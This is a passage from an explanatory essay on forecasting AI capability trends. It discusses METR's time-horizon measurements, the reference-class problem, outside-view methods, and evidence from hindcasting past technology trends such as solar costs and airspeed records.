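Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon relative to a particular population of tasks, so a model can have a different horizon for each kind of work. METR's trend line mainly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks before November were self-contained and clearly specified, and a program could score the results. METR compares a two-hour task to work that a new employee or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could finish in two hours.

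The programmer could easily misread the chart for this reason. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If the same ratio held between contractors and her, a bug she fixes in half an hour would count as a task of 2.5 to 9 hours on METR's scale. An AI that fixes half of such bugs may be performing as the chart predicts, even though it seems to her to have a horizon of only 30 minutes.

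METR has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic scoring. A colleague may still refuse to merge a program that passes its tests. These findings imply that the trend line for ordinary work is lower, but they don't show whether its slope is different.

### METR's November 2026 update

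On November 20, METR published a new set of evaluations that addressed the shortage of hard tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) test publicly available models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

The main result is that the exponential trend continued, with the doubling time of about 3.6 months and the working-week horizon described above. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the new tasks include more open-ended ones and some that would take people far longer than any in the original set.

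The longest task times are estimates. METR already had this problem in January, when people had completed timed attempts at only five of its 31 longest tasks. Paying several experts to spend a week or more on the same task is expensive, and some of them will fail. If the new estimates are about as accurate as METR's earlier ones, a task listed at 40 hours could plausibly take anywhere from 10 to 160. Errors on different tasks partly cancel out, so the horizon should be more accurate than the individual estimates, but consistently overestimating long tasks would affect both the level and the slope of the trend.

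METR also tested judgment, meaning work with no quick way to check whether an answer is good. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Faisal adds that OpenAI acknowledged a similar gap between judgment and checkable work in its own data.

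These results matter because judgment is a large part of research. Even if a model can carry out a week-long experiment, someone still has to decide which experiment is worth running. Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist mentioned earlier for his work on agent benchmarks, told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him. He welcomed the more creative evaluations but said that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

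However, the judgment tests cover only one point in time, so they can't show a trend. A count of useful designs is also a poor measure of early progress. If last year's models produced nonsense and this year's produce plausible designs with a serious flaw, the count is zero in both years. METR would need to repeat the tests on later models, preferably with partial credit, to show whether judgment is improving more slowly than coding or only started from a lower level.

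### Whether the trend carries over to other work

Whether a field has a lower level or a slower slope matters a lot in practice. If AI's time horizon in a field is a tenth as long as in software but doubles at the same rate, every 3.6 months, the field is about a year behind. If the horizon takes twice as long to double, the field falls further behind every year.

METR's follow-up work supports the first possibility. It found similar exponential trends in other domains, with very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. In *Against the METR graph*, written for Transformer, Witkin argues that this is weak support because the benchmarks for other domains have the same faults as METR's, and in some cases worse ones. Witkin says that their tasks are also unrealistic, that many of their human completion times are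 guesses, and that AI companies train aggressively for all of them. Several charts with the same bias would agree even if they were all wrong.

METR concedes much of this, including that its tasks are much cleaner than real work and that some of its times are estimates. Of the faults Witkin lists, estimated times and tidy tasks mostly affect the trend line's level, unless the error grows with task length. Training for benchmarks is a more serious problem for the slope. If companies put more effort each year into tasks that resemble the tests, every trend line will become steeper, and ordinary work may improve more slowly than any of them.

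One way to check a trend line is to compare it with records of how companies use AI internally. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons from METR-style forecasts with those from data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own research work. For the same models, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. An estimate for the best model available on September 1 was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's figure works out to about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

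A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the November rate. If the gap were constant, real research work would follow METR's chart with that delay. Naam's claim about slower growth is the stronger challenge because it concerns the slope. But it covers only about four months at one company, and we have already seen how unreliable short-run slopes can be.

The size of the gap is uncertain as well. For the forecast side, Naam converted Epoch Capabilities Index scores into time horizons instead of using METR measurements. The 80% horizon is also unusually sensitive to method. METR (2026) explained in a January note that its curve has too few parameters to fit the 50% and 80% points separately, so a model that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

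Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length cause more trouble. Suppose a model succeeds on three equally common tasks 98%, 80% and 20% of the time. It solves the task of typical difficulty 80% of the time, but a randomly chosen one only 66% of the time. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that a leading model from late 2025 had an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty and about five minutes for randomly chosen ones. METR's own estimate was 42 minutes. Its researchers replied that their method is meant to approximate the horizon for randomly chosen tasks, and suspected that the reanalysis had counted errors in the estimated task times as real differences in difficulty.

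Real work probably varies more than benchmark tasks do, and some of it can't be done at all. If a quarter of employees' requests are impossible or too vague to carry out, even a perfect model will succeed only 75% of the time, so it will have no 80% horizon at any length. Impossible tasks, which Naam discusses as an objection, would make the observed horizon far shorter than the forecast one without showing that the model lacks ability. A 50% horizon would be a fairer comparison, since a moderate share of impossible requests distorts it less.

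The Remote Labor Index shows a very different result for real work. It avoids two of Witkin's complaints, because clients paid for its projects and people judge the results. The best score was 2.5% in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. The odds of success rose 27-fold in those 13 months, from about 1:39 to about 7:10, while the programmer's odds rose ninefold over a similar period.

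Part of the increase came from better set-ups and larger budgets, which the Center for AI Safety's earlier tests didn't hold constant. Anthropic also advertises its score on the index, so companies now have a reason to train for this kind of work. But the jump is too large to dismiss, and it shows that rapid improvement has also reached tasks that a program can't grade, such as a bathroom render, where the client cares about things that no automatic test covers.

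The index doesn't test the kind of judgment that METR's evaluation-design task requires, because someone else has already decided what to make. It also doesn't sort projects by length, so its scores can't be turned into a doubling time, and a score of 41.3% can't grow 16-fold again. The increase is consistent with Naam's complaint about reliability. An employer who needs four out of five projects to be good enough would have rejected the best system in October 2025 and would still reject Fable 5.2, despite the benchmark's fastest year of improvement on record.

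## The reference-class problem in judging AI progress

The Remote Labor Index has only about a year of history, so a forecaster can't tell from its scores what usually follows a year of such rapid improvement. She has to look at other cases, and her answer will depend on which ones she picks.

The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty with two made-up statistics. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. These figures don't determine whether John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, should move there. If English people with tuberculosis make up less than a tenth of each group, both figures could be true whether Madeira helps all of them or harms all of them.

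The reference-class problem arises because a case belongs to many classes, the outcome may be more common in some than in others, and the frequencies alone are no reason to prefer one class. In a 1949 passage quoted in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach wrote that finding the probability of a single event requires first putting it in a suitable class. He advised choosing the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but statistics for narrow classes tend to be unreliable. For the couple planning a kitchen, the 95% Wilson interval for the chance of an overrun is 40% to 89% using all ten neighbours and 5% to 70% using the four who hired the same builder, so the more relevant class leaves them less certain.

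Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects not only the view that probabilities are frequencies but also versions of all its main rivals. If a probability is a physical tendency, someone has to specify which set-up has the tendency. If it is a degree of belief, a person can pick any number that fits with her other beliefs. But the number is a poor guide to action unless it depends on evidence, and then she has to decide which evidence counts. Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. For example, Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and the two don't conflict. But Hájek concedes that this leaves open which one Smith should act on.

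*A Unifying Perspective* denies that there is a reference-class problem, because it regards probabilities as the predictions of models that people construct. But a forecaster still has to choose a model. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, as a car insurer does. It argues that they can't solve the problem for an individual case, and the next year of AI progress is one.

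### The outside view and construction costs

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) distinguishes two ways of forecasting. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the details of the case, such as the plan and the progress so far. A forecaster taking the outside view ignores most of those details and looks at how similar cases turned out.

*Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces a well-known example. In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a school curriculum. After about a year, the members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

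Kahneman explains in a later account, *Beware the 'inside view'*, that the team had extrapolated from the two chapters it had already written, which were easier than the others. The programmer's forecast carries the same risk, since the tasks her set-up learned to do first were probably among the easier ones. Kahneman also calls the accuracy of the expert's figures, which came from one person's memory of a few projects, a fluke.

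Construction costs provide much better data. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports average cost overruns of 44.7% for rail projects, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Flyvbjerg used data from 172 completed roads to calculate how much a planner should add to a new budget. A road estimated at £100 million needs a budget of £115 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £132 million for an 80% chance.

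Reviewers first used such figures in 2004, on a proposed Edinburgh tram line. Its promoters had added 25% to their base cost of £255 million, bringing it to about £320 million. Based on the rail figures, the line would need a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance. According to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016*, planners have since used the method in countries including the Netherlands, Denmark and Switzerland.

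The method suits roads because 172 projects with different sites and budgets are fairly close to separate trials, and the outcome is always final cost compared with estimated cost. The causes of overruns also seem stable. Flyvbjerg attributes most overruns to optimism and deliberate understatement, and found that cost forecasts did not become more accurate over 70 years. But he warns that a suitable class is harder to find for new technologies, and that past cases may not predict an outcome more extreme than any of them.

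### Candidate classes for AI

A forecaster could compare recent AI progress with at least four kinds of past case:

| Class | What belongs in it | Roughly independent cases | Effect on a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI booms | Periods of high hopes and fast-growing investment in AI | Two finished, one in progress | Lowers it |
| Technology curves | Technologies whose performance people measured for decades | Dozens, or fewer if many share causes | Usually supports further growth, but some curves stopped abruptly |
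| Deep learning's record | Yearly gains since 2012 | 14 years of one technology, perhaps worth two cases | Raises it |
| Past AI forecasts | Dated predictions about AI that have come due | A handful of groups of forecasters | Early ones lower it, recent ones raise it |

The first class needs careful wording, because a class containing only "earlier AI booms that stalled" has a stall rate of 100% by definition. A fair class includes every AI boom, even the current one, whose outcome nobody knows yet.

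The record of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, is more relevant to the question but contains less information than it seems to. If *n* yearly gains have an average correlation of *r* with one another, they are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent gains. Fourteen gains with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but it is unlikely to be near zero because successive models come from the same companies, chips and methods. By the same formula, sixty technology curves with a correlation of only 0.1 are equivalent to about nine independent curves.

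People also disagree about what deep learning's record shows. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes two camps. One points to scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it, and which have held over several orders of magnitude. The other expects current methods to run into limits, and notes that developers may use up the supply of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032.

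Past forecasts show how forecasters err, so they can help correct a person's judgement, but they are not direct evidence about AI. Counting them is also misleading because many come from the same few groups. In one collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI, about 70% come from the first AI scientists, a close-knit set of 1990s futurists, and people who answered one interviewer's questions in 2011 and 2012. Sarma and colleagues add that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show how well calibrated its methods are.

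### How often early AI researchers were too optimistic

The breakdown of those 65 forecasts comes from Muehlhauser (2016), a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Muehlhauser traced many famous predictions to their original sources to find out whether AI's history really was one of repeated hype.

The years from 1956 to 1973 best fit the story of overoptimistic AI forecasts. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that by 1978 machines would tackle the hardest problems in science. By the mid-1970s, most researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be, and the British government had ended its support for AI research at all but two universities.

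Even in this period, optimism was less extreme than people now tend to think. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article made at least one clear mistake, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected machines to match adult human intelligence within 20 years, but 42% thought it would take more than 50.

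Muehlhauser concludes that the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems rather than human-level AI. Companies were investing in these programs, which applied rules taken from human specialists. The collection contains only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and none had much to do with expert systems. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the peak of the boom, because they remembered the earlier disappointment and wanted to avoid another.

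There is one clear case of leading researchers expecting human-level AI much too soon, which is weak evidence that they always do. Enthusiasm and investment have twice run ahead of what AI could do. The second case suggests that useful products don't keep a boom going, since one expert system was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. But both booms relied mainly on handwritten rules, whereas deep learning gets its abilities from data, so its limits may be quite different.

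### Arguing from what trends usually do

A common argument for caution is that AI progress is a fast trend and most fast trends soon slow down, so it will too.

Nobody can check the first premise until "soon" and "slow" are given numbers. Even if every fast trend slows eventually, only 5% would end in a given year if trends lasted 20 years on average and were equally likely to end in any year. The first AI boom lasted about 17 years, and one historian Muehlhauser cites dates the second from 1975 to 1985. That is two endings in 27 years, or about 7% a year. Including the 14 years since 2012 lowers the figure to 5%. Two endings are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that a stall next year can be unlikely even though every finished boom stalled.

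The second premise depends on the scale used to measure progress. METR's time horizon recently grew about tenfold a year, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years, so AI looks much faster. But Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores contain almost the same information as METR's horizons, and they rise at a fairly steady rate. There is no obvious way to decide whether gaining a given number of points a year is faster than doubling the number of transistors every two years.

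Even if both premises are true, the conclusion may not follow, because AI might belong to a narrower class with a different base rate. For instance, fast trends backed by rapidly growing research budgets may last longer than others, or end more suddenly when the money runs out. The slowdown might also be mild. If METR's doubling time rose from 3.6 months back to seven, the growth rate would roughly halve, but time horizons would still more than triple every year.

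The opposite argument is that AI progress has continued so far, so it will continue. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to put numbers on this. If something has happened in each of *n* years, the chance that it will happen in each of the next *m* is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

METR's record of AI time horizons covers about seven years. From that record, Laplace's rule of succession gives an 89% chance that growth will continue for another year, but only a 53% chance that it will continue for another seven. The rule assumes that every year has the same unknown chance of growth, that the years are otherwise independent, and that all values of that chance were equally plausible at the start. None of these assumptions is clearly true of AI. The rule also applies only to outcomes that occurred every year. Time horizons have kept growing, but the growth rate has changed, so the record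 doesn't count as seven years of tenfold growth.

Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) describes how the speed at which chips carried out instructions one after another rose for decades, through several changes of hardware, then stalled in 2004 because of power use and heat. The number of transistors per chip kept growing. Someone who predicted in 2003 that chips would keep improving because they always had would have been right about transistor counts but wrong about speed.

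People who understood the hardware had some warning. A researcher who checked the industry's technical roadmaps for Muehlhauser reported in the comments that the roadmaps described the main problems well in advance and included warnings of a possible stall between 2003 and 2005. But editions from those years still set speed targets that proved far too high, and the researcher found nobody who had firmly predicted the stall.

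### Disputes over the term "outside view"

By 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, thought that "outside view" had come to mean too many things. *Taboo "Outside View"* lists uses that include extrapolating a trend, trusting expert surveys, averaging several methods, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The evidence for the outside view comes from forecasts based on reference classes, so applying the term to other methods gives them credibility that this evidence doesn't support. Kokotajlo recommends dropping both "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method instead.

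One reviewer replied that people also misuse words like "truth", and that asking what a speaker means would be enough. Another commenter still finds the terms useful for separating arguments about patterns from arguments about mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the reviewer's milder proposal very sensible but stood by the original one.

Kokotajlo's advice to name the specific method instead of saying "outside view" works well for METR's chart. Someone who extends the trend line may call this the outside view because she ignores how the models work, but Kahneman's team also extrapolated its own progress, and he calls that the inside view. If she says she is extrapolating one technology's record, she avoids a dispute over the label, and readers won't think that the success of forecasts for road budgets supports hers.

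### Using a causal model instead

Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, treats the outside view as ordinary induction, much like fitting a regression to past projects. Disputes about it often turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side insists that its own examples are the relevant ones. Armstrong argues that a good causal model settles such disputes.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Schools rewarded for higher test scores, for example, may find ways to raise scores without teaching children more. Central banks can nevertheless use GDP as a target. The law applies when people who control a measure gain from distorting it, and no single shoe factory would benefit from misreporting its sales to change national GDP. Once we know this mechanism, we don't need to ask whether central banks are more like schools or something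 else.

Early AI provides some support for this approach. In 1965, no AI boom had yet ended, so there were no past booms from which to calculate a base rate. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus instead criticised the methods that researchers were using. In a 2016 study, Muehlhauser judges those criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, but admits it is hard to know whether they would have seemed convincing at the time.

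Armstrong accepts that some strong trends, such as the growth in transistors per chip, have no agreed explanation. One commenter replied that experience explains the chip trend, since manufacturers get better at making chips as they produce more of them. The causes of AI progress are partly understood, so a causal model can narrow the choice of reference class, but forecasters still have to choose one.

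### Two weightings of the same evidence

In a 2013 post, Muehlhauser recommends using several reference classes, weighting each by its relevance, and then adjusting the result for anything else the forecaster knows. The post is partly a response to a dispute between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. For unprecedented events, Yudkowsky prefers to reason loosely from causes and draw only rough conclusions, while Hanson trusts categories that have already proved useful on familiar problems. Combining classes avoids relying on only one, but the forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give each.

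Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that METR's time horizon will grow at least as much next year as it did last year. The percentages in the second column are invented. One set of weights is higher for reference classes with many cases, and the other is higher for classes whose causes resemble those of current AI progress.

| Class | Chance of matching last year's growth | Weight favouring many cases | Weight favouring similar causes |
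|---|---|---|---|
| AI booms | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Technology curves | 30% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Deep learning's record | 80% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Past AI forecasts | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Weighted average** | | **39%** | **64%** |

Both sets of weights are defensible, and they put the forecast on opposite sides of 50%. Equal weights give 45%, but that figure depends on how the forecaster divides the reference classes. If she splits technology curves into electronics and everything else, and both halves still give 30%, the average of the five classes falls to 42% without any new evidence.

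It will take several results to tell which weighting is better. If growth matches last year's, someone who began with equal confidence in the two weightings should put 62% on the one that gave the 64% forecast (0.64 / (0.64 + 0.39)). If the forecasts stayed at 39% and 64%, growth would have to pass the same test five times in a row to favour that weighting by more than ten to one.

Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, also recommends consulting several models but argues that every reference class already depends on a model of the world. Tesla's share price had spent 90% of the previous year between $200 and $1,000, but that range was useless as a guide when the price was $1,800. Manheim instead used the prices of options, contracts whose value depends on where investors expect a share price to go. Manheim told a commenter who wanted a rule for weighting classes that weights were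 better than nothing but a useful model mattered more. With a good model of share prices, the choice between reasonable classes makes less difference.

### Tests for a reference class

The forecaster should choose her reference class before she knows what base rate it yields, and write the rule for inclusion clearly enough that someone else would assemble the same list. Otherwise she can keep redefining the class until the result matches her view. She should also define in advance what counts as a similar gain.

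A reference class should consist of cases whose causes are similar to those of the new case. In a 2013 post, Muehlhauser treats this as the main condition for relying on a reference class. Deep learning's record meets this condition best, although causes can change even within one technology, as they did when companies began training reasoning models. The earlier AI booms meet it less well because their methods were so different. They are more relevant to whether investors will lose patience.

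A reference class should also contain enough cases. To estimate a base rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a forecaster needs about 96 independent cases. A margin of 20 points requires about 24. Road projects can meet the stricter standard, but AI booms and deep learning's record can't meet either.

Finally, the reference class should have produced good forecasts before. A forecaster can check this by going back to an earlier date, making a forecast from only the cases known then, and comparing it with what happened. Deep learning's record gives mixed results on this test. In March 2025, METR's long-run trend correctly implied that time horizons would keep growing, but its 7-month doubling time was too long.

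The programmer might make her own list of coding benchmarks on which the best score rose from about 25% to about 75% within a year, then look up what share of the remaining failures models eliminated the next year. She would have to include benchmarks that people stopped using because models had either solved nearly everything or stopped improving. She may find only a few cases, all from the same boom, so even if models eliminated two thirds of the failures in every one, she shouldn't be very confident that her set-up will do the same.

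## How long fast trends have lasted in other technologies

The programmer may find only a few coding benchmarks that resemble her list, but researchers have collected cost records for dozens of older technologies, from transistors to beer. A forecaster can measure how well trends hold up by making forecasts from earlier dates in these records and comparing them with the later data, a method called hindcasting.

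### Testing rules of progress on old data

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six rules for how costs fall by using each to predict past costs of 62 technologies from earlier data. They had 10 to 39 years of data on each technology. Under a generalised Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, also called the experience curve, it falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles.

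Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate. In almost every case, total production grew roughly exponentially, so both rules predicted nearly the same costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two rules' errors were usually similar in size and direction. Their forecasts would differ if production suddenly grew faster or slower, but the records contain too few such cases to show which rule is right.

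Nagy and colleagues used solar data up to 2009 to predict that electricity from household solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. Allowing for the typical error, the range was 3 to 12 cents for 2020 and 0.4 to 11 cents for 2030. They also found that a rule combining time and production fitted past costs well but forecast later ones badly, so a close fit is a poor reason to trust a more complicated curve.

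### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors should be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ,

where *y*ₜ is the log of the cost in year *t*, *μ* is the average yearly change (the drift), and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. The shocks accumulate, so after a bad year the technology carries on from its new level instead of returning to the old line. METR's straight-line fit treats each model's distance from the line as temporary. The random walk forecast costs more accurately on average, especially over short periods.

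Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from *m* past yearly changes and extends it *τ* years. Each future year brings a shock with variance *K*², and these add up to *τK*². Her estimate of the drift also has a variance of *K*²/*m*. Because she multiplies that estimate by *τ*, it contributes *τ*²*K*²/*m*. The variance of her forecast error is therefore

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

The table gives the part in brackets.

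| Past yearly changes used | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 9.2 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 6.6 |

The typical error is proportional to the square root of these figures. A forecaster who uses only the last two yearly changes because the recent trend is faster should therefore make her error bars 22% wider at two years and 38% wider at five years than if she had used six changes.

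This assumes that she knows *K*. If she has to estimate it from the same few changes, the expected squared error, relative to her estimate of *K*², is larger by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). This factor is 5/3 for six changes and infinite for three. The programmer has only one yearly change, so she can't estimate *K* and would have to use an estimate from other cases.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies, each based on five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted size. Forecasts improved with more years of data, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. If trends had changed so often that old data was misleading, shorter records should have given better forecasts.

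Progress showed no significant tendency to fall short of the forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that it was slightly slower than predicted. This is some evidence against the idea that improving technologies usually slow down soon, although most of the 53 technologies were improving far more slowly than AI.

A trend can also continue despite some years that go against it. The price of solar modules fell by about 10% a year on average, but *K* was 0.15, so the model implies that the price would rise in about one year in four even with no change in the trend.

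### What follows an unusually fast year

Farmer and Lafond traced the extra error to the way fast progress in one year tends to be followed by fast progress in the next. Their model implies a correlation of about 0.24 or 0.45 between one year's change and the next, depending on how they estimated the effect. If a technology improves faster than its average in one year, roughly a quarter to a half of the excess should therefore carry over to the next.

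METR's time horizon has grown about 3.6x a year since 2019 (1.9 doublings), and METR's latest estimate is 10x a year (3.3 doublings). If the horizon behaved like these costs, and the latest figure reflected a single fast year, it would grow about 4.6x to 5.8x next year (2.2 to 2.5 doublings). But growth has been faster than the long-run average since 2023, and several fast years in a row are better evidence of a lasting change than one.

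Fast progress in electronic components shows much less carry-over from year to year. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, used distributors' catalogues to track 29 capabilities, such as memory clock speed. They set the frontier near the best 1% of each year's products and counted a rise of more than about 26% as a substantial advance. Bursts of such advances lasted a single year in 77.8% of cases. On average, the year of an advance supplied 79.3% of the total gain over that year and the next two, compared with the third it would supply under steady progress.

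The method makes progress look more concentrated than it is, because every three-year window starts with a big gain by definition and a year of missing data ends a burst. Still, the data cover capabilities rather than costs, and a big yearly gain was usually not followed by another. AI has already departed from this pattern, because METR's horizon has grown by far more than 26% a year on average since 2019. The programmer has seen only one jump, so the components are a more worrying precedent for her own list.

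### Letting a trend fade

Forecasters can also assume that a trend will weaken. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested this on the 1,001 series of the M-competition, a large comparison of forecasting methods. The series covered things like company sales, economic statistics and population. For *h* periods ahead, their damped forecast is

current level + (*φ* + *φ*² + … + *φ*ʰ) × current trend.

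If *φ* is 1, the trend continues in full. If it is 0, the forecast is flat. In between, each step is smaller than the last. Gardner and McKenzie chose *φ* separately for each series, using only the earlier data, and measured the average error as a percentage of the true value:

| Periods ahead | Full trend | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 17.9% |
| 12 | 19.9% | 16.7% |
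| 18 | 24.8% | 21.7% |
| All | 18.1% | 16.2% |

Damping reduced the average error by about a tenth, but the median error by only about a twentieth (from 8.8% to 8.4%). *Damped trend Modelling* lists later studies that support damping, including a review that called it a benchmark "for all others to beat".

Damping helps partly because a series that has just risen quickly has probably had some good luck, and a forecaster who extends the whole rise assumes that the luck will continue. Real trends also weaken, and the error from ignoring this grows with the forecast horizon.

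Damping fails when the trend is strong and lasting. Most of the yearly series in a subset of 111 had strong trends. The damped-trend method damped only about 20% of them, and it was about as accurate there as the full trend. A rival system that damped every series had a good median error but made some extremely large mistakes. *Why the damped trend works* explains that fitting the damping parameter *φ* automatically chooses among simpler methods, from one with no trend to one with a fixed trend. The evidence therefore supports estimating the amount of damping from the data rather than shrinking every fast trend by habit.

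For AI, damping the trend has little effect on a one-year forecast but a large effect on a five-year one. Suppose METR's horizon grows by 3.3 doublings a year and a forecaster damps the trend in its logarithm with an illustrative *φ* of 0.9. Forecast growth falls from 10x to 8x over one year, and from 100,000x to about 5,000x over five. Gardner and McKenzie damped trends in ordinary units, so their results don't show whether 0.9 is sensible for an exponential trend.

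### Solar panels and aircraft

Solar modules cost about $1,910 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013 (both in 2013 dollars), a 2,330-fold fall. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year over 38 years of data. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the airspeed record rose by 16 mph a year until 1956 and then by 129 mph a year. It reached about 2,200 mph in 1976 but has not risen since.

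In 1976, someone extending the post-1956 trend would have predicted more than 8,600 mph by 2026. Extending the average since 1903, about 30 mph a year, would have given around 3,700 mph. Both forecasts are wrong, but the one based on the recent speed-up is much worse. The trend had accelerated eightfold 20 years before it stopped, so acceleration alone is no sign that a trend will last.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post, suggests that a smart engineer could have calculated the limit of the last type of engine, and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next type. That is plausible, but the post gives no example of anyone who did so at the time.

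Coal power is a clearer case of a predictable limit on how far costs could fall. Farmer and Lafond note that fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and that the price of coal has shown no long-run trend in 150 years. Power stations already turn about a third of the fuel's energy into electricity, so even doubling their efficiency would only halve the fuel bill. Solar modules use no fuel, so they didn't have this limit.

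Chip makers also had customers for every improvement, while few buyers wanted aircraft that flew faster than 2,200 mph. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that Moore's law worked in practice as a way for the industry to coordinate. Companies could plan around the next doubling, which helped bring it about.

Forecasters have also predicted limits that didn't appear. Astral Codex Ten describes how official forecasts repeatedly and wrongly expected the growth of solar power to level off. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) concludes that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies that matter most for cutting emissions.

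The post recommends Lindy's law, a close relative of Laplace's rule of succession, for trends that nobody understands. In the post's version, a trend that has lasted *T* years has a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of lasting another *t* years. If AI's trend is dated from 2019, it has a 12% chance of ending within a year and a 42% chance of ending within five. Dating it from the apparent acceleration of April 2024 raises those chances to 27% and 65%. In 1976, the same rule would have given airspeed a 94% chance of rising for another five years.

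### Jumps above the trend

Progress can also far exceed its trend. AI Impacts looked for single steps worth at least a century of progress at the previous rate. Of 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one such step that clearly departed from the earlier trend. That share is an upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Only 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind, but they accounted for 14% of total progress on average.

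Neither of the study's two AI cases included a jump of even ten years' worth of progress. The first case was the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The second was image recognition in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a major competition, though there were only two earlier years to compare it with.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, attributes some of the large jumps to steady progress crossing a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but until 1919 none had the range to cross the Atlantic non-stop. The first one that did was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. The programmer's list can jump in the same way, since she scores each task as solved or unsolved. Ten tasks could go from unsolved to solved in one year because her set-up passed a threshold it had been approaching for several years.

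Long pauses followed several jumps. After the Egyptian pyramids, nearly 4,000 years passed before anyone built a taller structure. British warships grew along a curve that, if extended, would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern*, a civilian ship launched shortly before then, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for 40 years. But some speed-ups last. Western Europe's book production doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards.

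### Which trends get into the data

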